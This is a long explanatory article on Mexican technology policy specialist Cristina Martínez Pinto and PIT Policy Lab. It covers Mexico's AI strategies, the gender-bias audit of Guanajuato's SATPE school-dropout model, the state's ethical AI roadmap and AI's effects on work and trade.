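# Cristina Martínez Pinto on responsible AI policy in Mexico and Latin America

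## From Mexico's first AI strategy to PIT Policy Lab

Cristina Martínez Pinto is a Mexican technology policy specialist who founded and runs PIT Policy Lab, an organisation in Mexico City that advises governments and international bodies on digital technology in Latin America. PIT stands for public interest technology, which means designing, using and governing digital technology for the common good, starting from human rights and inclusion. Earlier, she co-founded IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities, civil society groups and public agencies that tried to give Mexico a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI).

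The work matters to the region largely because Mexico went years without a national AI plan. The country announced an AI strategy in 2018, let it lapse after a change of government, and didn't have another until September 2026. In between, people outside the federal government did much of the country's thinking about how public bodies should use AI. At least one state, Guanajuato, was already using a model to predict which pupils might leave school, and PIT Policy Lab's best-known project examined that model for gender bias.

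Martínez Pinto studied international relations at the Tec de Monterrey and earned a master's in public policy from Georgetown University in 2017, according to the Beeck Center, a Georgetown institute where she sits on the advisory board. She also worked as a digital development consultant at the World Bank and led the AI for Good Lab at C Minds, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Constanza Gómez Mont founded C Minds, a women-led Mexican organisation that works on technology, society and the environment.

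Much of PIT Policy Lab's current approach was already in use at C Minds. In Opinno's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Benefit Everyone in Latin America*, Martínez Pinto, then the lab's director, described a mix of policy development, pilots that could grow, training and coalition-building. The article gives school dropout as an example of the local problems that Mexican AI policy was addressing. In the article, she also argued that AI needs more women in technical jobs and in leadership, including in public policy. PIT Policy Lab, the first organisation to spin out of C Minds, began during the pandemic, after the birth of her first child.

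### The 2018 strategy and the coalition's agenda

Accounts of this period often confuse a white paper, a government strategy and a coalition's agenda. The white paper resulted from the Mexican government's decision in 2017 to start a national discussion of AI. Through a British development fund, Mexico and the United Kingdom commissioned it from C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy* treats the white paper as the strategy itself and lists its proposals, including a government office for AI, a national research centre, more postgraduate programmes, datasets that represent Mexico's population, and an ethics council that would issue guidelines and quality marks.

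The strategy proper came from the Office of the President, in March 2018 by the account of Gomez-Mont and Zapata (2020), in *Mexico*, a policy brief by two leaders of the effort. It had five actions:

- create an AI subcommission inside government, with official participation by industry, academia and civil society;
- document how industry was using AI and what it needed, along with good practice in government;
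- put the white paper's medium- and long-term recommendations out to public consultation;
- support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20;
- keep the work going through changes of administration, towards an official national AI policy.

On that last point, the strategy set out how to develop a policy but did not yet provide one. Its drafters had also foreseen the danger that would undo it.

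Malta Business Weekly, in an undated interview with Martínez Pinto, says the white paper was published in June 2018, three months after the strategy supposedly based on it. Perhaps officials worked from a draft.

It is harder to establish how much of this was Martínez Pinto's own work. The World Economic Forum's profile of Gómez Mont credits the white paper to C Minds' AI for Good lab without naming authors, and the OECD cites it as "E. Martinho-Truswell et al." Martínez Pinto directed the lab and spoke for the white paper in the Maltese interview, so she could plausibly have helped write it, though neither source confirms this. There is even less evidence that she contributed to the government's strategy. The Beeck and Stimson biographies mention the coalition and the lab but not the strategy. She can safely be described as a co-founder of the coalition and the leader of the lab behind the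 white paper.

Several institutions share the credit for founding IA2030Mx. In the Maltese interview, Martínez Pinto described it as a coalition that C Minds co-founded and co-led. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda* counts nine founding institutions, while Zapata and Gomez-Mont count ten and report that the coalition grew to more than 110. One of its early products was a national survey on AI, which had over 1,500 respondents and covered every Mexican state.

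In late 2019 the coalition began drafting the agenda. C Minds chaired six working groups, on ethics; government and public services; research; skills and education; data, infrastructure and cybersecurity; and Mexicans living abroad. More than 400 people contributed, and the coalition published the agenda in 2020. According to the Inter-American Dialogue, Claudia del Pozo managed the agenda, so most of the credit for running the work belongs to her and the working groups.

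In the Maltese interview, Martínez Pinto offered one explanation for why neither document lasted. She said the main challenge to creating and then sustaining a strategy was "the change in administrations both federal and local levels". Her remedy was to have champions for AI among public servants and legislators. The strategy appeared only months before the 2018 election, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that much of the government's digital work then halted as priorities shifted. They also insist that the coalition was stronger than ever, though they were judging their own project.

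The fullest outside assessment comes from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, and is based on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in 2021. The Recommendation starts from human rights, human dignity and sustainability, derives principles such as transparency, responsibility and privacy, and sets out policy actions for governments. It is not legally binding. To help states apply it, UNESCO offers a readiness assessment, a method for judging how prepared a country is and where its laws, institutions or data fall short.

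UNESCO's assessment of Mexico, *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), describes a country that had lost its early momentum. The federal digital strategy for 2021 to 2024 contained nothing on AI and consisted mostly of guidelines on austerity and the use of government computer equipment. The federal budget had no line for AI, and spending on information technology equipment fell from 0.69% of programmable federal spending in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023. Mexico scored 8.33 out of 100 for strategy on the 2023 Latin American AI index, compared with a regional average of 35.41. UNESCO relied on Zapata and Gómez Mont's account for its history of 2018, so its description of Mexico as a regional pioneer does not independently confirm theirs.

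Flores (2025), a Mexican engineering professor, also discusses austerity in the case study *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, arguing that the policy keeps the country a user of foreign technology. Flores credits IA2030Mx with advancing research and training talent, but names no programme or result that readers could check.

Another weakness of the agenda was that no federal body had to carry it out. The coalition, a group of volunteers and institutions, could not instruct a ministry or fund a programme. The OECD lists the coalition and the economy ministry as responsible for developing the agenda, and leaves implementation to the National AI Alliance, a forum launched in the Senate in 2023, "and other actors". The estimated budget was €120,000 a year. The coalition's own board reports on progress, and the results of its evaluation are not public.

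In June 2025, Ponce told a government forum that Mexico still had no national AI strategy (*Estado actual de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, 2025). Federal policy has since restarted. Secihti's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas* (2026) reports that the science ministry and the digital agency presented ten non-binding principles in January 2026, including that no one should automate a decision that cannot be explained. A National AI Plan followed in September and takes up those principles, according to Salazar's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* (2026). El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) describes the plan's infrastructure, training and public projects as barely under way. Hora Cero's October column *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) refers to Mexico publishing its "first" national AI strategy, although the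 Office of the President had launched one eight years earlier, which suggests how little that effort left behind.

### What public interest technology means

When Martínez Pinto left C Minds' lab to start a new organisation, she built it around public interest technology, an idea then better known in the United States than in Mexico. Her clearest statement of it is *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Practice* (Martínez Pinto, 2024), a sole-authored article in the Social Innovations Journal. She describes public interest technology as an opportunity for professionals of different backgrounds, with technical or other skills, to "leverage digital technologies to the service of the common good". The approach calls for human rights to be central when people design, develop and deploy technology, and for diversity, equity and inclusion to guide its responsible use.

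The definition describes people and how they work, so no device or program counts as public interest technology merely because of what it does. Martínez Pinto does not distinguish the field from related ones, so the distinctions here follow the ordinary use of the terms. Civic technology usually means tools that residents use to deal with government or with one another, such as a website for reporting potholes. Open government is a way of running the state by publishing records, answering for decisions and letting citizens take part, and some of it can be done without digital technology. AI ethics is concerned with which values should govern AI, and work in that field can end with a statement of principles.

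A school dropout model shows the difference. Pupils never use it, so it is hardly civic technology. An open government campaigner might press the ministry to publish how it works, and an ethicist might say that it should treat girls and boys fairly. A public interest technology project should address both points from inside the ministry, with people who can read the code and people who know the schools. One project can belong to several of these categories.

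Taken literally, the definition requires expertise beyond engineering. Teams have to consider rights at the design stage, because a legal review just before launch comes after most of the choices. Someone also has to check who is missing from the data, the team and the consultation.

The definition leaves "common good" undefined. A company selling facial recognition cameras to a city could say that they serve public safety, while residents could say that they threaten privacy. The residents could cite the human rights condition, but the definition does not specify who would settle the dispute or what result would show that a project had failed. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards defining public interest technology* (2024), Anne Washington and Joanne Cheung call on technologists to spell out what the public interest consists of and to be more open about conflicts of interest.

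Other definitions are a little more specific. The Ford Foundation's *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology*, from a major funder of the field, includes regulation as well as design and deployment, and puts the experience of historically marginalised groups at the centre. *Defining public interest technology*, an academic text, describes practitioners as intermediaries between communities and technical teams. PIT Policy Lab presents itself similarly in VC4A's *PIT Policy Lab*, as a bridge across sectors. The lab also aims to open the field's money and careers to people in the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia. The American texts do not stress this aim.

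### How the lab works and who pays

According to its World Economic Forum profile, PIT Policy Lab does applied research, advises on policy, drafts pilot programmes and develops technology products. It also offers educational institutions a 40-hour course, PIT 101, on technology trends, governance and policy work from a Global South perspective. These descriptions are the lab's own, but the three projects in Martínez Pinto's article used most of these methods. In Guanajuato, the lab and its partners tested a government model, trained the ministry's technical staff to repeat the test, and wrote an ethics guide and a checklist. A study of women who do small paid online tasks, many of which supply data to AI systems, combined interviews with software tools and a policy forum. The third project, with UNESCO, was a research paper on AI and Indigenous peoples.

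Each depended on partners outside Mexico. The Guanajuato work won one of five grants in a competition that USAID, the United States' foreign aid agency, launched in early 2022. The lab shared the grant with Itad, Athena Infonomics and Women in Digital Transformation. An international feminist AI network selected the study of online workers for its second round of research. Martínez Pinto's own career also has links to Microsoft. According to the podcast Let's Talk AI, she co-wrote a report that Microsoft commissioned on AI in the Borderplex, the region around El Paso and Ciudad Juárez. The Baker Institute also credits her with a Responsible AI fellowship from the Stimson Center and Microsoft. None of these sources gives amounts, so it is unclear from them how much the lab relies on any one funder.

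Martínez Pinto ends the 2024 article by complaining that organisations led by women from the Global South, and by minority or underrepresented groups, struggle to find "financing that go[es] beyond seed funding", though she offers no figures. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Keys to unlocking an inclusive and just tech future* makes a related point about founders from marginalised communities, but it concerns the United States and belongs to a sponsored series.

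Martínez Pinto's complaint was about the money to follow up existing projects, so the lab's list of international backers doesn't necessarily contradict it. A competition can pay for an audit and a set of workshops, but someone else has to pay for the second audit after the ministry has retrained its model or the staff who took the workshops have left. The need for follow-up money is also the practical argument against depending on foreign grants, because the donor sets their timetable and subject.

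Corporate funding raises a different concern because Microsoft sells AI to governments and so has an interest in the advice they receive about adopting it. This is not evidence that Microsoft influenced anything Martínez Pinto wrote, but Washington and Cheung want practitioners to disclose this sort of relationship, and the podcast's description does at least name the commissioner. The 2024 article does not discuss when corporate funding is compatible with the public interest.

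USAID, one of the donors, ceased to operate as a separate agency in July 2025. Martínez Pinto has made no known statement on what this changed for PIT Policy Lab. The Guanajuato project had already produced its audit, guide and checklist, but any follow-up there now needs a different funder.

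## Gender bias in Guanajuato's school dropout system

The dropout model that PIT Policy Lab examined in Guanajuato covers junior secondary school, roughly ages 12 to 14. It is part of the state education ministry's Early Action System for School Permanence, or SATPE by its Spanish initials. The ministry's *Política Integral de Permanencia y Recuperación* reports that more than 15,000 pupils leave school at this level each year, a rate close to 4%. Ricaurte and Nájera's *SATPE* (2024), a study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, gives a lower rate of 3.1% for 2022–2023, which still put Guanajuato among the three worst states in Mexico.

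### From school records to a list of names

SATPE uses records the ministry already held. Ricaurte and Nájera list a monitoring system that follows pupils from preschool onwards, the state's catalogue of schools, a survey of learning called RIMA and information about teachers. The ministry combines these databases and feeds 16 variables into the model. The study doesn't list the variables, but some probably measure low marks, repeated failure and absence, which the ministry says elsewhere raise the risk of dropping out.

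The model is XGBoost, a widely used open-source program for machine learning. It works with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might check whether a pupil failed two subjects last year and then whether the pupil missed more than ten days of school. A single small tree predicts badly, so XGBoost builds many in order, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds their results into one score. It learns patterns from past pupils, some of whom left school, and applies them to current ones. The patterns need not be causes. For example, a pupil's absences may predict leaving because the pupil has already started work.

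The model gives each pupil a percentage risk, which SATPE converts to a traffic-light rating of red for the highest risk, yellow for some risk or green for none. Schools receive a list of the pupils most at risk and an action framework, which suggests what heads, teachers and families can do. Any action then depends on the school. The World Bank gave technical assistance, and a private consultancy, Antenalabs, developed the model for the prototype.

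Published timetables for the system differ, even within Ricaurte and Nájera's study. Early in the study, the researchers describe a prototype in the 2020–2021 school year and a pilot from 2022 to 2023. Later they date the prototype to 2022–2023, when it covered 671 schools, half of the state's public junior secondary schools, and produced its first list in early 2023. All 1,342 schools then joined in 2023–2024. The second timetable is more plausible, because the ministry also dates version 0.1 and its pilot to 2023, and version 0.2, for every school, to 2024. Ministry slides from November 2022, hosted by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OECD OPSI, 2022), appear to date the database cleaning to 2021 and the alert system's development to 2022, which would be too late for a prototype in 2020–2021.

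The audit covered an early version of the model, before most schools had seen a list.

### The audit and the tools that came with it

PIT Policy Lab found its partners through a USAID competition, the Equitable AI Challenge. *Introducing Winners of USAID's Equitable AI Challenge* reports that 28 semi-finalists attended an online event in February 2022 to develop their proposals together. PIT Policy Lab and its three partners formed a consortium there. The project ran from September 2022 to April 2023, according to Itad's *USAID's Equitable AI Challenge* (2022).

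The ministry had first focused on privacy and data protection. The consortium wanted it to consider gender as well, and ran workshops for its staff on gender, human rights and technology. The consortium also wrote an ethics guide and a checklist for officials. The guide explains what AI is and where it can go wrong, with case studies and questions for decision-makers. The checklist takes policymakers and technical teams through six phases of developing a system, with questions on regulation, data use, design and decision-making. Martínez Pinto wrote in 2024 that the ministry's leaders were using these resources across their projects and planned to introduce teachers to AI ethics. PIT Policy Lab later helped the state write a broader AI roadmap.

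For the audit, the team used AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit for finding and reducing bias in machine learning models. According to SATPE's OECD OPSI entry, the plan was to test the toolkit on both the input data and the system's preliminary results. An auditor chooses a protected attribute, here sex, and decides which outcome counts as favourable, such as approval of a loan. In SATPE, the favourable outcome is presumably a warning, because a warning should lead to help. The toolkit then compares girls with boys.

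There are several ways to measure gender bias in a dropout model, and two matter here. The first compares the share of all girls whom the model flags as at risk with the share of all boys. The second compares how often the model misses girls and boys who really are at risk, which in a test on past records means pupils who did leave school. Each missed pupil is a false negative, and the false negative rate for each sex is the number of missed pupils divided by all at-risk pupils of that sex.

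The choice between these measures could change whether an audit finds bias. The ministry says that dropout affects boys in particular, so an accurate model should flag more boys than girls. An auditor who compared only the flagging rates would record a bias against girls where there might be none. Comparing false negative rates avoids this problem but requires reliable records of who dropped out.

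*Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, a paper on gender bias in models that predict grades, groups methods of correcting bias by when they intervene. An engineer can change the training data, for instance by giving more weight to the records of girls who dropped out. The engineer can also change the training process to penalize unequal errors, or change the predictions afterwards, perhaps by turning a girl's light red at a lower score than a boy's. Changing the predictions may be the simplest option, but it treats two pupils with the same score differently because of their sex, and a ministry would need to be ready to defend that to parents.

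Martínez Pinto's article and the public summaries from two partners, Itad and Athena Infonomics, do not specify the measure or the correction that the team used, so readers cannot tell from the summaries what the audit's best-known number means. The most likely place to find both details is the consortium's full 2023 report on preventing and reducing gender bias in school alert systems.

### What the 4% could mean

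That number is 4%, and the people involved describe it differently. Martínez Pinto, in the article she signed alone, says the team identified and mitigated "a 4% gender bias" that wrongly classed girls as not at risk. In Athena Infonomics' *Equitable AI in Education*, the bias could have led the system to misidentify "up to 4% of at-risk girls". Itad's *Promoting more equitable and ethical AI use* (2024) goes further, saying that the consortium prevented 4% of at-risk girls from being missed, or four in every 100. (The ministry's dropout rate of nearly 4% is unrelated.)

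Martínez Pinto's wording suggests a difference between girls and boys, while Athena's suggests a share of girls. An example with invented figures shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys really are at risk of leaving school.

| Invented case | At-risk girls missed | At-risk boys missed | Gap between false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses 4% of each sex | 40 | 40 | None |
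| The model misses girls more often | 240 | 200 | 4 percentage points |
| A correction finds more of the girls | 200 | 200 | None |
| A correction finds fewer of the boys | 240 | 240 | None |

If there are 1,000 at-risk girls and 1,000 at-risk boys, a model that misses 40 of each misses 4% of the girls but has no gender bias by this measure. A model that misses 240 girls and 200 boys has a bias of four percentage points and misses 24% of the girls. The second model is far worse for girls, but a press release could truthfully use "4%" for either the first model's miss rate or the second model's gender gap.

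The table also shows why "mitigated" needs explaining. An engineer can close a four-point gap by finding 40 more girls, or by missing 40 more boys, which doesn't help any student. Corrections often do some of each, and they can also add false alarms. To judge this one, a reader would need to know how many girls and boys were missed before and after it, and how many were wrongly flagged. It would also help to know whether the team counted yellow as a warning and how large the test sample was, since a small gap in a small sample can arise by chance. None of the three accounts gives these details.

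The partners' accounts may mostly agree. If the gap was four points and the correction lowered girls' false negative rate to the boys' rate, the model would find 40 more of every 1,000 girls at risk, and Martínez Pinto's "4% gender bias" and Itad's four in 100 would both be right. This is a guess, and even if correct, it wouldn't support Itad's further statement that the research is helping 4% more girls to receive support. In the invented example, the model would find 800 girls instead of 760, an increase of about 5%. More importantly, the audit covered only whether the model finds girls at risk, not whether they then receive support.

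The effect is probably modest in absolute terms. If about 15,000 pupils leave each year and fewer than half are girls, then 4% of the girls who leave is fewer than 300 a year, spread over 1,342 schools. Correcting the software may well be worthwhile, since the fix is easy once someone knows how to make it, but it would address only a small part of the dropout problem.

The source of the bias is also unclear. Genevieve Smith, who was USAID's gender and AI fellow, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that after finding the 4% bias, the team looked for variables that might reflect gender. Her example is attendance, because girls may miss school during their periods and the system could penalise them for it. But in a dropout model, absences should raise a girl's risk score and make the system more likely to flag her needlessly, which is the opposite of the reported error.

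The ministry's own account of why pupils leave may offer a better explanation. Boys more often leave for informal work to support their families, while girls may leave because of pregnancy, early unions or an unequal share of care work. A girl with good marks and regular attendance could leave suddenly for one of these reasons, and school records might give little warning. Consistent with this, a webinar summary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, attributes the exclusion of at-risk girls to "varying indicators between genders". If this explanation is right, changing the weights or the cut-offs can help only to a limited extent, because the model lacks information needed to identify these girls.

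Every description of the 4% comes from the consortium, its funder or an event where one of its members spoke. The project won the research prize at the 2023 EQUALS in Tech Awards, which recognise work on the digital gender divide, but the prize does not replace an independent test. The ministry's staff could run one, since Martínez Pinto reports that the consortium trained them to use the toolkit on other models. They would have had good reason to do so when they updated SATPE to version 0.2, because retraining a model can undo an earlier correction. The ministry's summary of that update mentions improvements to the model and to the action framework but no fairness test.

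### Whether pupils stay in school

Ricaurte and Nájera give the most critical account of SATPE, stating that the system "has not contributed to reducing school dropout". They read public documents, filed information requests and interviewed three people from the public and private sectors who had helped develop or implement the system. They did not interview pupils, parents or teachers.

This is good evidence of who built SATPE, what it cost and which rules it followed. For example, the state paid about 2.1 million pesos for cloud hosting and 12.3 million for the Power BI software that processes school records and indicators. The evidence on dropout is weaker. The researchers give no figures for their statement about it and do not attribute the statement to any of the interviewees. The interviewees were generally positive about the system and thought it had made school leaders more aware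 of dropout. The first list had appeared only in early 2023, partway through a school year, and results for 2023–2024 were not yet available. It would be safer to say that nobody had yet shown a reduction in dropout.

Their finding on privacy is better supported, because it comes from official replies and the notice itself. For SATPE, the ministry relied on an existing privacy notice from its school services office, which allows it to use data to build or change its databases and for operational and statistical purposes. Ricaurte and Nájera accept that this notice covered the use of the data, but object that it left families' rights to see, correct, delete or oppose the use of their data as an afterthought where SATPE was concerned. A parent who read the notice would learn that the ministry kept a database, but could easily miss that a model might mark their child red.

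Families were not told about the prediction, and the omission of this basic step is hard to reconcile with the consortium's account. Athena and Itad both describe a ministry that was already thinking about privacy and needed to look beyond it. The consortium's recommendations, as Martínez Pinto lists them, do include transparency and ways to consult the people a system affects. A fairness toolkit can't check for either because it analyzes only data and predictions.

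It also can't measure what happens in classrooms. According to Smith, teachers received the predictions without understanding how to question them or use them properly. That could erase the benefit of a correction. A newly flagged girl gains nothing if her teacher ignores the list, and she may be worse off if the teacher takes a red label as a judgment of her ability.

Peru's experience shows how much this step matters. In late 2020 its education ministry launched Alerta Escuela, a web platform where head teachers and tutors could see each pupil's risk of dropping out and find guidance on helping. In the World Bank blog post *Early warning systems can help prevent dropouts*, Alegría and Chumpitaz Torres report that the platform did not make its users more inclined to take preventive action, and that dropout did not fall. The ministry had designed and evaluated it during distance learning,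 so it might do better with pupils back in class. Still, an audit could have found that Alerta Escuela treated girls and boys equally even though it did not reduce dropout.

Guatemala is the most useful comparison because researchers there tested a warning system in a randomised trial. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, a World Bank working paper, covers about 4,000 schools in a country where nearly 40% of sixth graders drop out before completing ninth grade. According to the World Bank's *Guatemala* (2025), one group of schools received training and a manual, a second also received a list of at-risk pupils, a third received all of this plus nudges, and a control group received none of it. Schools were assigned at random, so a later difference in dropout between the groups would be hard to attribute to better schools or richer families. The design also let the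 researchers test whether the list adds anything to training alone. The programme reduced dropout only modestly.

That result makes it plausible that SATPE could help, but it doesn't replace a test in Guanajuato. The Guatemalan programme focused on pupils leaving primary school, many of whom never start the next stage, whereas SATPE serves pupils already in junior secondary school, where a much smaller share leave each year. The lower dropout rate leaves less room for improvement and makes any effect harder to detect.

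Guanajuato may already have some of the data it needs to test whether SATPE keeps pupils in school. Its pilot in 671 schools had a control group and an intervention group, although Ricaurte and Nájera do not say whether the ministry chose them at random. The ministry also lists a World Bank evaluation among its achievements for 2023, without giving the results. If the two groups were similar at the start, comparing how many pupils left each would be a better test of SATPE's value than any measure in AI Fairness 360. Splitting the results by sex would show whether girls benefited as much as boys, which the audit was meant to help answer. All 1,342 schools are now in the system, so the state no longer has an untreated group. It would have to rely on the pilot or vary the support that schools receive along with the list of at-risk pupils.

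## How governments should adopt and regulate AI

The SATPE audit covered one model in one Guanajuato ministry. In 2024 PIT Policy Lab worked with the state's innovation institute and UNESCO's Mexico office on a broader plan for how government, firms and universities should use AI. *Hoja de ruta hacia el desarrollo e implementación ética* (Tróchez Ardila, Aparicio González et al., 2024) sets out that plan and is the fullest statement of responsible adoption in Martínez Pinto's work.

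Lucía Tróchez Ardila and Edgar Aparicio González, two senior consultants at the lab, coordinated and prepared the text. Martínez Pinto and three people from the innovation institute, including its director general, helped write it, and UNESCO staff gave technical guidance. The state therefore helped write recommendations addressed to itself. That probably made them easier to accept, and it may also explain why they contain so little that officials could later fail to deliver.

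The one-page preface is the only part of the roadmap that Martínez Pinto signed alone. In it, she calls AI a catalyst for economic and social development, wants its adoption to be fair, transparent and centred on people, and hopes that other states will follow Guanajuato in writing such plans with the participation of several sectors. The specific proposals, including ethics committees and audits, appear only in the joint text.

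### Sixty people and four workshops

The team first mapped the organisations that build, use or are affected by AI in the state. It then ran four workshops in July and August 2024, plus an online session on the UNESCO Recommendation. Each workshop included a talk on ethical AI in the relevant sector, and participants listed challenges and opportunities in an exercise. The roadmap's summary reports more than 60 participants, while an annex gives exactly 60 for the workshops. Of these, 19 came from universities, colleges and research centres, 17 from public bodies, and the remaining 24 from business groups, startups and entrepreneurs' communities.

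The participants' accounts are more useful than much of the plan built on them. One business participant complained that firms were using AI as a black box, without real thought for data quality. Officials described information stuck in silos and said that most of their agencies' ethical and risk rules did not cover AI. They also had no purchasing rules with ethical criteria for AI. One official pointed out that a bad forecast costs public money and, in a disaster, leads to deaths.

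According to the annex on method, the team had little time and found it hard to map the key organisations, choose representative participants and balance men and women. Elsewhere the annex says that the workshops achieved gender balance, but the figures are 21 women and 39 men. It also recommends more participation by civil society when the state writes a full AI strategy. This understates a large gap, because a diagram in the roadmap places civil society beside government, business and academia, but the roadmap lists actions only for the other three.

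### What each sector is supposed to do

The roadmap groups its proposals under five lines of action:

- AI talent and skills;
- digital literacy and lifelong learning;
- rules and regulation;
- collaboration between sectors;
- public awareness of what AI does.

It then spreads them over three phases. The first is for learning about ethical AI and building networks. In the second, organisations work out what they need before they start using AI, so that they don't buy a system just because it is fashionable. In the third, those that have done well share their methods and set an example.

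| Phase | Government | Firms and startups | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge and activation | Hold forums, run and evaluate pilots, train officials | Work with educators on courses, fund joint research | Hold workshops on AI ethics, build networks |
| 2. Deployment | Diagnose needs, govern data, analyse impacts, set up ethics committees | Train staff, publish use cases, name people responsible for data | Train staff and students, reward progress, study risks |
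| 3. Ethical leadership | Open an AI observatory, offer model policies, keep training | Add AI to codes of conduct, carry out regular audits | Create leading programmes, teach the public why human oversight matters |

None of these actions has a named agency, a date, a budget or a penalty. According to the annex, the team's framework defined deadlines, but the phases have no start or end dates. "Government" is supposed to set up ethics committees, but no particular ministry has to do it. The strictest item in the table may be the regular audits, which firms would carry out under their own codes. OECD's *Roadmap Toward the Development and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Guanajuato* (2026), a catalogue entry, describes the document as turning UNESCO's guidance into practical steps, and they are practical enough, but nobody is obliged to take them.

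The roadmap is openly incomplete as a strategy. It recommends that the state turn the actions into programmes and write them into its planning documents, such as the next administration's government programme. A policy lab can't assign a ministry's budget, so this was a sensible place to stop. But Mexico's 2018 strategy stopped at the same point and was abandoned when the government changed. Guanajuato's workshops took place shortly before a new governor took office, though the new administration signed a preface, which is a better start than the federal strategy got.

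The order of the phases is a more serious problem because it is part of the plan itself. Government pilots are in phase one, but data governance, impact analysis and ethics committees don't come until phase two. A ministry following the plan could test a model on real pupils or patients before anyone had to assess how it might affect them. Yet the roadmap warns of "discrimination by design" when an organisation fails to assess a system's risks from the start. With SATPE, for example, the education ministry was already developing its model when the consortium asked it to consider gender. Moving the impact analysis ahead of the pilots would fix this with little effort.

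The roadmap also omits purchasing rules, although officials had said in the workshops that they had none. A private consultancy built SATPE's prototype, and a ministry has most power over a supplier when agreeing the contract. It could then demand separate error rates for girls and boys, access for auditors and a new test after each update. The roadmap praises Helsinki's AI Registry as a model of transparency but proposes no public register for Guanajuato. An observatory in phase three would study the government's uses of AI, which is useful but would not necessarily tell parents which system had scored their child.

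### What Guanajuato has done since

There are signs of activity in Guanajuato. Noticias NPI's *Guanajuato da un salto hacia el futuro con el programa Guanajuato Inteligente* reports that the governor presented a programme with six strategic lines, which more than 26,000 residents had helped to shape. He also presented an AI tool called Esperanza, which would be central to carrying it out. Universidad de Guanajuato's *Presentación de buenas prácticas institucionales en inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes ColmenIA, a strategy for the ethical and critical use of AI with more than 20 initiatives. The strategy includes Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with protection for the university's data.

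ColmenIA resembles what the roadmap asks of universities, and parts of the university took part in the workshops. But many universities were writing AI policies by 2026, so the roadmap may not have led to this one. Esperanza is a better test of the roadmap's influence. If the state had an ethics committee, it would probably have examined the tool before launch, and a published impact analysis would show whether it did.

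It is unclear whether Guanajuato has set up the committees or the observatory. The roadmap was to be made permanent through the state's government programme. Gobierno de Guanajuato's *Programa de Gobierno 2024-2030 Diagnóstico Estatal* (2025) presents that programme as the guide to the state's development over six years, so a commitment there to impact analysis, rather than a line about promoting innovation, would carry some weight.

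### Jobs and trade with the United States

Martínez Pinto's writing on AI and work addresses both the US and Mexican governments. In May 2025 the Baker Institute, a public policy institute at Rice University in Houston, published *AI and US-Mexico Relations: The Future(s) of Work*, which she wrote with Rodrigo Ferreira, Armando Guio Español and César Uribe. According to Ferreira's *New report on AI and The Future(s) of Work*, the report draws on a February 2025 symposium of experts from the United States, Mexico and elsewhere in Latin America. It covers the prospects for regional cooperation, shifts in US AI regulation and how generative AI had changed the Latin American workforce.

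According to the Baker Institute's *Cristina Martínez Pinto* page, the paper makes three policy recommendations, though the page does not list them. Proposals from the symposium give an idea of the direction, but may not match the paper's three. According to Rice University's *Baker Institute symposium explores AI and future of work*, participants wanted the two countries to align their policies, study AI's effects on Latin American labour markets, expand educational exchanges and write rules that encourage ethical use. They also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets organisations try out a technology under supervision and learns what rules it needs. Guio Español argued for sandboxes again in a May 2026 article, for which the Baker Institute lists no other author.

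A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* (Sánchez García, Aparicio González and colleagues, 2026), considers what AI could do to Mexican factories as Mexico, the United States and Canada review their trade agreement, the USMCA. Martínez Pinto is one of its four authors, and two of the others work at PIT Policy Lab. Among Mexican companies that use some digital technology, only 2.1% use AI, compared with 18.7% of large companies. The paper warns of a two-speed economy in which big exporters automate and sell more while small suppliers fall behind and factory jobs decline.

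They describe three possible futures and consider this one the most likely. They rate the second, in which trade continues under constant uncertainty, as moderately likely, and the third, in which new technology spreads widely and workers retrain in time, as unlikely.

The fear is reasonable, but the ranking is weakly supported. The paper uses cross-impact analysis, a method that rates how strongly each factor in a system affects the others. Its factors are automation, the labour market, American perceptions of Mexico and the USMCA review. Of the 12 links between them, ten are rated "high" and two "moderate". Ratings this similar do little to distinguish one future from another. The paper concludes that American perceptions and the review drive the system, but those two factors differ from the other two by only one rating each.

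The evidence on robots presents a similar difficulty. Mexico installed 5,594 industrial robots in 2024, against 34,164 in the United States, and the paper treats this gap as evidence for the two-speed future. Slow automation could equally mean that fewer Mexican workers will lose their jobs to machines soon. The paper rightly says that the recent split between rising exports and factory employment calls for "analysis rather than inference".

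Estimates of the jobs at risk vary too. The working paper puts 65% of Mexican employment in the high-risk group. The Guanajuato roadmap had estimated that automation could transform or displace 30% of the state's jobs within a decade, citing an OECD report on employment across many countries. These figures measure different things, and workers at risk won't necessarily be laid off. A state planning its training budget would need local figures by occupation.

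The paper's advice is sounder than its forecast, because most of it would make sense in any of the three futures. Sánchez García and colleagues want Mexico to treat retraining as economic infrastructure, with partnerships between employers and training bodies in each sector. They say large exporters that benefit from new investment should help their suppliers modernise, and that public money for this should depend on measurable improvements. They also want the government to publish regular figures on automation, employment and suppliers, and to use the USMCA's existing chapters to agree on rules for industrial data.

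If funding depended on results, the state could withdraw it from a supplier that failed to improve. The Guanajuato roadmap has no such penalty for a ministry that never sets up an ethics committee. But the authors don't say which agency would provide the funding, or how much.

### A law, sector rules or principles

UNESCO's readiness assessment of Mexico is a starting point for the debate on national rules. The National AI Alliance, the forum launched in the Senate, asked for it in June 2023. UNESCO worked with Centro-i, a Mexican organisation whose team assessed law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. More than 250 people and organisations contributed, and experts met in 18 round tables. The assessment recommends that Mexico map its AI sector, bring its legal framework together, decide which institutions will govern AI and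 then issue a strategy.

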